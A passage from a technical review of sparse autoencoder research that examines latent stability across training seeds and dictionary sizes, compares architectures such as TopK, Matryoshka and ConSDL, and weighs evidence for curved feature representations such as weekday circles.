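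The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and added the reconstruction error to that latent's decoder vector. If the SAE has represented everything else correctly, the result is one of the true features in the plane. Clustering these corrected vectors recovered some of the directions the SAEs had missed. The procedure is not a practical remedy, because it relied on knowing the number of features, but it shows that a reproducible subspace can have true feature directions even when the latents inside it are unstable.

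### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in other runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none.

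Their classifier used six properties of each latent: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder constant, and how crowded its neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average cosine between the latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. With all six properties, the classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. With crowding alone it did so 82% of the time, and with firing frequency alone only 61%.

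Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a dense region should leave more freedom to choose directions. Perhaps crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every run to represent in detail, while isolated latents arise by chance in a single run.

Crowding could also produce false matches, since a dense region is likely to contain some direction within the threshold. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The typical correlation between their activities was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were real counterparts and not just nearby directions.

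Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the matches are arbitrary members of a shared subspace. It doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation of instability, because the check covered only stable latents, and the shared subspace is meant to explain the unstable ones. The crowding result is harder to reconcile with that explanation. If unstable latents were alternative ways to divide a small region, one might expect them to be crowded together, but in Pythia-70M they tended to be isolated.

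The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models with almost no loss of accuracy. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six properties to that model's typical values. It then reached 77% accuracy, compared with 82% for a classifier fitted to GPT-2.

Stability fell sharply when too many latents were active. With 64 active latents, 64% of all latents were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most latents never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is the most that the spark condition allows.

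Lim and colleagues warn that they used the same order of training data in every run, which probably makes latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also kept the order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. All three studies therefore measure sensitivity to the starting weights, and stability may be lower when the data change too.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A canonical set of features should also persist through a change in dictionary size. Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching" SAEs of different sizes. They added one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction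 latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added to them.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2 Small, adding a latent from the larger dictionary usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. They classified these latents as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. This let them turn a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288. Adding novel latents and swapping reconstruction latents both lowered the error on average, but adding raised L0 while swapping mostly lowered it.

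The larger dictionaries contained novel latents, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square", so the larger dictionaries were not simply more detailed.

Leask and colleagues examined such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It approximates each decoder vector as a sum of a small number of more basic directions. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The meta-SAE's directions also tended to resemble the latents of smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic, and that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set.

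These experiments are better evidence against particular dictionaries than against the existence of true features. Anyone who believes in superposition would expect a network with 768 dimensions to need more than 768 latents. A latent may be composite even if the feature behind it is not. Because of absorption, a meta-SAE could find "scientist" in an "Einstein" latent even if the network represented Einstein by a direction of its own. A network might also store related features along similar directions, which would produce much the same meta-SAE results. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

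Dictionary size does not affect seed stability consistently. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs diverge more as they grow. Gerasimov and colleagues tested more models and layers and got mixed results. The table shows the share of unstable latents in some of their TopK SAEs.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
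|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Size alone therefore doesn't determine stability. In layer 4 of GPT-2, larger dictionaries were more stable, as one would expect if the small ones had too few latents for all the features. In Pythia, the largest dictionary was far less stable, perhaps because it had more latents than it could use well.

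Song and colleagues produced both problems with artificial data. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine between runs was only 0.60. With 160 latents for 80 features, the dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. Each run had found the features, but the spare latents differed between runs, so agreement between runs can be low even when every run has succeeded.

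### Poor optimisation, ambiguity or noise

Unstable latents come from similar regions in different runs and tend to represent recognisable pieces of words, so they are not pure noise. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. During a short period of further training, some of these latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction at least a little.

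The same pooled dictionary is the best evidence that the instability comes partly from training. It contained far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE, while explaining almost as much variance and doing about as well on tests of interpretability and sparse probing. A good, mostly reproducible dictionary therefore exists for this layer, but a single training run does not produce it, which fits the view that the methods are immature. The plateau at 8% does not contradict that view, because a training run can settle on a poor solution that more data may not fix. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they needed several runs to build the dictionary and have not shown that one run could achieve the same.

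The idea that some regions have no preferred basis also remains plausible, and would explain why the unstable share stops falling and why subspaces match across runs better than latents do. But the artificial example produced the same pattern from features that had definite directions, and in the real network the shared region has hundreds of dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

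Rare features may account for much of the rest. A network could represent thousands of fragments such as "Tor", "Tro" and "wr", each too rare to get a latent in every run. Different runs would then learn different fragments, all of them real. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. If this explanation is right, much larger dictionaries should contain the unstable latents of many small ones. If the unstable latents are instead arbitrary divisions of a continuous region, larger dictionaries should keep producing new ones.

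### TopK on artificial and real data

TopK SAEs recovered simple artificial features far better than other designs in the easier test by Korznikov and colleagues. In a small test by Song and colleagues, with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK latents had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Random directions would score nearly 0.6 in so small a space. But on real activations, Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, while Song and colleagues found it more stable.

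The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 next to Song and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 58 to 64 active latents.

| Design | Stable latents, GPT-2 | Unstable latents, GPT-2 | Explained variance, GPT-2 | Average cosine, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 | 0.82 |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 | 0.77 |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 | 0.49 |
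| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 | 0.47 |

The reversal is probably due in part to latents that rarely or never fire. Song and colleagues included them in the average, and their L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries had many. Such latents are unlikely to point in the same direction in different runs, so they lower the score. The L1 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues also explain less variance than TopK dictionaries, so part of their stability may come from leaving out the parts of the activations that are hardest to decompose consistently.

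If TopK is less stable on real activations than on the simple artificial data, the two must differ in some way that affects TopK. The real activations could still have a sparse basis, because unequal feature frequencies were enough to make TopK miss more than half of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' harder test.

The greater stability of L1 SAEs also does not mean that their latents are closer to the network's features. In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, L1 runs would tend to learn the same absorbed dictionary, while some TopK runs might learn that dictionary and others the true one.

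## Whether better architectures, objectives and scale remove the failures

The view that SAEs are merely immature is most convincing when researchers find the cause of a failure and fix it by changing the method, as they have done several times since 2024. It is harder to tell whether the repaired dictionaries are closer to the network's features, because a change can improve only the score it was designed to improve.

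### From gates to nested dictionaries

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty with the Gated SAE. It computes two values for each latent using the same encoder direction. One determines whether the latent fires, and the other sets how strongly it fires.

Suppose a latent's reading is 1 when its feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. An ordinary encoder can suppress the false reading by subtracting 0.3, but this also lowers the true reading to 0.7. A gate can instead block readings below 0.3 and leave the true reading at 1. This is equivalent to applying a threshold to a single reading, as JumpReLU SAEs do.

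On language models of up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, but their latents were not clearly more interpretable. Raters who did not know which design each latent came from judged 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

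TopK also avoids shrinkage, because it needs no penalty, but it uses as many latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK lets the number vary, but this worsened its results in the easier artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

None of these changes deals with absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, from 2025, are meant to. They arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

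$$L = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert h - \hat h_{1:\ell} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat h_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that group.

The earlier example, with a parent feature on 10% of tokens and a child on 2%, shows how the new loss penalises absorption. Suppose the first group has room only for the parent's latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent is present, the first group omits only the child's direction $c$, and its average squared error is 0.02. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present, so the first group omits $p + c$ on those tokens and the error doubles to 0.04.

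It also encourages hedging. The first group has a single latent, and its error is lowest, at about 0.015, when that latent points along $0.97p + 0.23c$, which matches neither feature. Matryoshka SAEs may also be less stable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared seven designs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and the Matryoshka dictionaries agreed least across seeds. If one defect in the method caused all the failures, we would expect them to shrink together, but here one fix made other failures worse.

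### Dead latents and the shape of the activations

A latent that never fires is called dead. Dead latents waste capacity, and their number depends heavily on the network. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical TopK SAEs on many models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

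They traced the difference to the average activation $\mu$. Before the ReLU, the reading of a latent with encoder direction $w$ is

$$w \cdot h = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(h-\mu)$$

where the first part is the same for every input. Imagine a network in which one entry of the activation is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that starts training with a weight of −0.01 on that entry has 10 subtracted from every reading, so it never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 always does. Dead latents receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they cannot learn their way out.

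The severity of the problem depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the entries. If readings vary normally, the share of latents that the ReLU keeps silent at the start is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. With $\gamma = 1$, practically no latent is dead. With $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold 3, the share is 39%. TopK adds a second way to die, because latents that point along $\mu$ win every competition for the few active places. For 8,192 latents with 64 active, a similar formula puts the total at about 98%.

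Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that the ReLU kept at zero and 0.89 with the share that never ranked high enough to be active. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. An SAE can learn to subtract the average by itself, but in severe cases it learned so slowly that 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps.

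On ESM3, an SAE trained on centred activations also recovered more known biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with four times as many latents, so centring did more than reduce dead latents. This is a good example of what the immature-methods view predicts, because the cause, formula and remedy all agree. It has limited relevance to language models, though, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents at the middle layer of every language model they tried.

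Language models have a related problem in a different place. Attention layers move information between tokens, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that their outputs occupy a surprisingly small part of the available space. The measure was effective rank. To compute it, one finds the activations' principal directions, expresses the spread along each as a share $p_k$ of the total, and takes

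$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Activations spread equally over all $d$ directions have an effective rank of $d$, and those spread equally over only half of them have an effective rank of $d/2$. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and the outputs of neuron blocks. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39% of an attention output's dimensions preserved almost all of its contribution to the model's predictions.

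Layers with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues therefore initialised the latents inside the subspace where the activations vary most. They also used an optimiser that does not update a latent's weights when the latent receives no gradient. With both changes, the share of dead latents in a dictionary of a million fell from 87% to below 1%.

They left the causal mechanism open. Simon and colleagues suggest that TopK rarely selects latents pointing in directions of little variation. Whatever the mechanism, low effective rank is a real property of the network that caused trouble for SAEs. It is still compatible with a sparse linear basis, since a few thousand sparse features can lie in a subspace as easily as in the full space. A failure can therefore originate in the network and still be fixed by a better method.

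### Agreement from a shared starting point

Seed instability is harder to fix. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same directions would be perfectly stable, so a method designed to increase agreement between seeds needs to be tested on something other than that agreement.

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025. The method first groups the activations into clusters and collects the cluster centres in a matrix $C$. Every decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. Tying the directions to real data is meant to leave them less freedom to differ between runs.

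Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that the runs in the original comparison all started with the cluster centres as their decoder vectors, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched decoder vectors from two runs, where lower means more stable, for an image model (DINOv2) and a language model (Pythia-160M).

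| Design | Starting directions | Distance, images | Explained variance, images | Distance, language | Explained variance, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In another experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The constraint slowed the runs' convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each decoder vector to its nearest counterpart in the other run had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it had fallen to 0.17.

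They also found a flaw in the measure. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres point roughly towards it and look similar despite their differences. The average cosine between two cluster centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 before centring, and about zero afterwards. The offset that causes dead latents can therefore also make dictionaries look more stable than they are.

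These experiments covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings, so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere. Choi and colleagues also tried to include them in their comparison but could not get stable enough results. Brzozowski and Chung's distinction is useful for other methods too. Agreement between runs is evidence that the data constrain the answer only if the runs started far apart. The convergence of ordinary TopK SAEs from random starts is therefore mildly encouraging.

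### Constraining the weights

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a remedy that ties each latent's encoder vector to its decoder vector. If a latent's decoder vector $d$ appears alone in the input, a faithful encoder vector $e$ should measure its strength as 1, so $e \cdot d = 1$. (The proof of the amortisation gap used the same requirement.) In ordinary SAEs, $e \cdot d$ is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for another group, which tends to be hard to interpret.

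Aligned training enforces the condition for every latent. It learns a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

For example, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.2, 0.5)$, the formula adds 0.8 to the first entry, so $e = (1, 0.5)$ and $e \cdot d = 1$.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this approach improved reconstruction at matched sparsity and left almost no latents dead, whereas about 20% were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. On Gemma, dictionaries trained from different seeds were also more similar to each other. Improvement on all three problems at once fits the immature-methods view better than the trade-offs of Matryoshka SAEs do.

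The outside check is weaker. Aligned SAEs did better on spurious correlation removal at every sparsity level on Pythia, but on Gemma only when more than about 110 latents were active. This is also one of the two tests Chanin advises against. Once training guarantees a good alignment score for every latent, the score no longer indicates that a latent is good, so interpretability would have to be measured again on the aligned dictionaries.

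Penalising large weights is a more familiar way to restrict a model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the sum of squared weights to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents whose encoder and decoder both matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most of that rise comes from the penalty reducing the number of live latents. With 40 latents active per token, all 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty, but only 1,699 were alive with it. The number of shared latents increased from at most about 330 to about 600. The baseline was also unusually unstable. Using nearly the same model, a smaller dictionary and no weight penalty, Lim and colleagues had found matches in both other runs for 64% of latents.

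Jedryszek and Crook tested latents causally by adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations during text generation and having a language model judge whether the text moved towards the latent's description. It did in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would reduce the figure to 8%.

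Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. An unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would test this, but they did not train one. Their method shrinks the encoder vectors of about 90% of latents to zero, whereas aligned training prevents any encoder vector from shrinking to zero. Both methods increased agreement between runs, so agreement can increase even when methods differ greatly in how many latents they keep.

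### Putting latents in order

Matryoshka SAEs impose an order on groups of latents but not within a group. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) treat every latent as the end of its own group, so the first latent must be useful alone, the first two must be useful together, and so on. They prove that if the spark condition holds and the data determine the dictionary, the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency.

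The theorem does little to address instability. If the data already determine the features up to their order, one-to-one matching makes the order irrelevant. Any practical benefit must come from how the new objective affects training.

On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active at a time, the directions learned by ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, against 0.48 to 0.50 for the other designs. On Gemma 2 2B, however, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents were less stable on average than Matryoshka SAEs. They were more stable only for roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 latents, to which the objective gives the most weight. The experiments included no causal test or probing that could show whether these latents are better features or merely the ones the method was designed to fix in place.

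### Solving for each input's code

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues propose, attacks the amortisation gap directly. It has no encoder. For every activation, it searches for the best code under the current dictionary, as Olshausen and Field did for images:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\lVert h - W_{dec}\,z - b_{dec}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

One training step has four parts:

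1. An iterative algorithm takes about 30 steps towards the solution and thereby chooses the active latents.
2. A second search recomputes the values of those latents without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. The method finds pairs of latents that are active together and have very similar decoder vectors.
4. With the codes fixed, gradient descent updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and a penalty on these similar pairs.

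Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial activations in 768 dimensions with 3,072 to 12,288 features, about 60 of them active at a time. The features were equally common in some versions and varied widely in frequency in others. ConSDL recovered the directions and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

TopK did well only on the easier cases. When all features were equally common, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones for 3,072 features, but only 0.18 for 12,288, little better than random directions. The dictionary was the right size each time. Searching for better codes after training helped only when the learned directions were good, so the search has to be part of training.

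This is strong evidence that some failures on sparse linear data are avoidable. But the features occurred independently, so the test does not show whether ConSDL avoids absorption. The similarity penalty would not prevent absorption, because it counts only pairs of latents that are active together, and a parent latent is never active at the same time as a latent that has absorbed the parent.

On activations from two image models and two small language models, the average cosine between matched decoder vectors from different seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between the matched latents' values was 0.78. These figures are 18% and 36% above the average of six other designs, but only 2% and 13% above the best of the six on each measure. The table gives results for CLIP with 12,288 latents, about 128 of them active. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a class of images.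 The times are for one token and exclude the time taken to run CLIP.

| Design | Agreement of directions | Agreement of values | Probing, one latent | Training time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.525 | 0.417 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.437 | 0.45 | 1.18 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.184 | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.694 | 0.276 | 0.49 | 6.15 |
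| TopK with negative values and isometry penalty | 0.683 | 0.588 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 | 0.52 | 8.77 |

A more consistent dictionary can have latents that are worse at identifying classes. The variant with negative values and an isometry penalty, which follows Nelson and colleagues, is the second most consistent in its values, yet its single latents are by far the worst at identifying classes. ConSDL had the best probing score here but scored slightly below the best method on the language models. With five latents on Pythia-160M, for example, it scored 0.78 against 0.80 for TopK. So ConSDL's extra consistency does not seem to come with a loss of information, but it has not made latents better detectors either. Choi and colleagues did not test whether changing a latent has the predicted effect on a model's output.

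In an ablation on Pythia, the search alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and the directions had an average agreement of 0.29. Recomputing the values without the sparsity penalty revived every latent and raised agreement to 0.84. The main obstacle was therefore shrinkage, the same bias that motivated the Gated SAE. About 3,200 near-duplicates remained. Adding the similarity penalty removed them but lowered agreement slightly, to 0.81.

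These results show that a more thorough search does not have to make codes for Pythia-160M less stable. This supports Nelson and colleagues' suspicion that optimisation caused the drop in stability they found with a multi-step encoder on that model. Some of ConSDL's agreement may still reflect its designers' choices. That agreement is also well below the near-perfect level reached on artificial data, and Choi and colleagues accept that real activations may deviate from sparse sums of directions.

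Training ConSDL takes about ten times as long as training TopK, and encoding one Pythia token with the largest dictionary takes about 22 times as long. All four models were small, so nobody knows whether the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

### Larger dictionaries

Choi and colleagues cite the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that larger dictionaries keep uncovering new concepts. But the additional latents can go unused. In an ordinary TopK SAE for the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about 130,000 of the million latents were live.

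A common remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains them to reconstruct whatever the live latents miss. In the scaling experiments on Llama's attention outputs, Wang, Ge and colleagues compared AuxK with initializing latents in the active subspace. At the largest sizes, dictionaries trained with AuxK had fewer dead latents but reconstructed the activations less well, so the revived latents contributed little. The number of live latents is therefore a poor measure of how much a dictionary has gained from its size.

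Enlarging a dictionary can also split its features into narrower ones, more often with some methods than with others. Choi and colleagues tracked a latent for golden retrievers while enlarging the CLIP dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and raising the number of active latents from about 32 to 128. With TopK and ReLU SAEs, the larger dictionary contained almost the same latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more. With ConSDL, the closest counterparts were six latents for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75. On all four models, ConSDL latents were more likely than TopK or ReLU latents to have several counterparts in the larger dictionary.

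Choi and colleagues regard this as finer-grained discovery, and the six latents do respond to different parts of the images. But the similarity penalty pushes apart latents that are active together, so the method itself may encourage such divisions. The dictionaries that agree best across seeds are also the ones that change more with size. Better training may settle which latents appear at a given size and still leave open which size is right.

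## Evidence that some representations are curved or not sparse

Researchers have found concepts in language models that vary along curves, as well as directions that are active on a large share of tokens. Not all of these findings are evidence against a sparse linear basis.

### Three different claims

People who deny that features are sparse directions may mean one of three things. The table compares these claims by whether every activation is still a weighted sum of a few directions and whether each feature has its own direction.

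| Claim | Example | A few directions per activation? | A direction for each feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are nonlinear | Two features share a direction and differ only in magnitude | Possibly | No |
| Features are linear but have several dimensions | The days of the week lie on a circle in a plane | Yes | No, the feature has a plane |
| Activations contain a dense part | Hundreds of directions are active on every token | No | Possibly |

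A dense component with many dimensions would directly contradict the idea that a network's representations have a sparse linear basis. A circular feature is compatible with such a basis because two directions span the circle's plane, but it removes the reason to interpret each latent as a feature. Nonlinear features may therefore make a sparse basis misleading even where one exists.

Suppose a network stores two letters in order by adding the first letter's direction at full strength and the second letter's at one tenth. "AB" is then $u_A + 0.1\,u_B$, and "AA" is $1.1\,u_A$. With one latent per letter, an SAE could reconstruct every pair exactly. But no linear probe can detect whether A comes second, because it would have to score "BA" above "AB", which requires giving B more weight than A, and also score "AA" above "AB", which requires giving A more weight than B.

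Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks trained to store and reproduce sequences learn to encode information in the magnitude of their activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes the result as "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. This shows that training can produce such features, but the networks were small and the tasks synthetic. A recurrent network must also store a whole sequence in one vector, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every token, which makes encoding by magnitude less necessary.

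### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for features with several dimensions. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, which would make a feature combining them reducible. A set of dog breeds with one direction each would also be reducible, because the breeds never occur together.

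"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder vectors and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. All three groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

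They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, respectively. They moved the activation of the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task.

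The plane is therefore enough for the model to determine which day it is. But a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, about as many as it would by guessing.

The causal test also does not show whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues noted that the days mostly formed seven clusters with nothing between them, although "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This matters for an SAE because, if the model also uses all the points between the days, the data cannot determine seven directions in the plane.

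### Seven states or a ring?

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and two other models represent the days of the week along a continuous curve. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but only when researchers intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

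They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute at most. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane altered it by one to two hours.
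- When a prompt was uncertain between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the days.
- In almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

The circle of weekdays, the standard example of a concept manifold, is therefore much weaker evidence against single directions than it seemed. Gupta and colleagues do not dispute the circular arrangement, which a list of seven latents would not show. They also point out that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

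The length of a line of text is a better candidate for a curved representation because it can take many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model tracks this length along a curved manifold. The result comes from a counting task and does not show how much of a model's activity has this form.

### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose a model uses every point of a circle with radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular axes describe the circle exactly, but an SAE's latents cannot be negative, so each latent covers only one side of its axis. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart are enough to describe the circle if two may be active at once.

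The picture changes if sparsity leaves room for only one active latent. With $N$ evenly spaced latents, no point is more than $\pi/N$ (in radians) from the nearest direction. The best the latent can do is to reach the closest point along that direction, so the largest error is

$$\varepsilon = \sin(\pi/N), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \approx \pi/\varepsilon$$

for small errors. Ten times the precision takes ten times as many latents, while the circle still has only two dimensions.

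| Largest error, as a share of the radius | Latents needed | Average variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 32 | 0.32% |
| 1% | 315 | 0.003% |

An L1 penalty favours splitting even when two latents can fire at once. Reconstructing a point halfway between two of the three latents requires both to take the value 1, for a total penalty of 2. With 32 latents, two neighbours can reconstruct the same point exactly with a total penalty of 1.005. The penalty keeps falling as latents are added, but the decreases soon become very small.

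*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines the concern that larger dictionaries will use their new latents on a common curve instead of on rare features. Suppose a circle occurs on 10% of tokens and has $N$ latents. Its average squared error is about $0.1\,\pi^2/(3N^2)$, and one more latent lowers this by about $0.66/N^3$. A latent for a new feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens lowers the error by 0.00001. By this rough estimate, adding a latent to the circle lowers the error more until the circle has about 40 latents.

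Forty latents are a small fraction of a dictionary of 16,000. But the same calculation gives about 140 for the surface of a sphere, and the number rises with the dimension because the error falls more slowly as latents are added. Curves alone are unlikely to use up a dictionary, but surfaces with many dimensions could. The examples found so far do not show how common such surfaces are.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

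A trained SAE could use a few latents that span the plane or many that each cover a stretch of the shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In capture, one small group of latents accounts for the whole shape. In shattering, each latent fires only in its own region. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire at every point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

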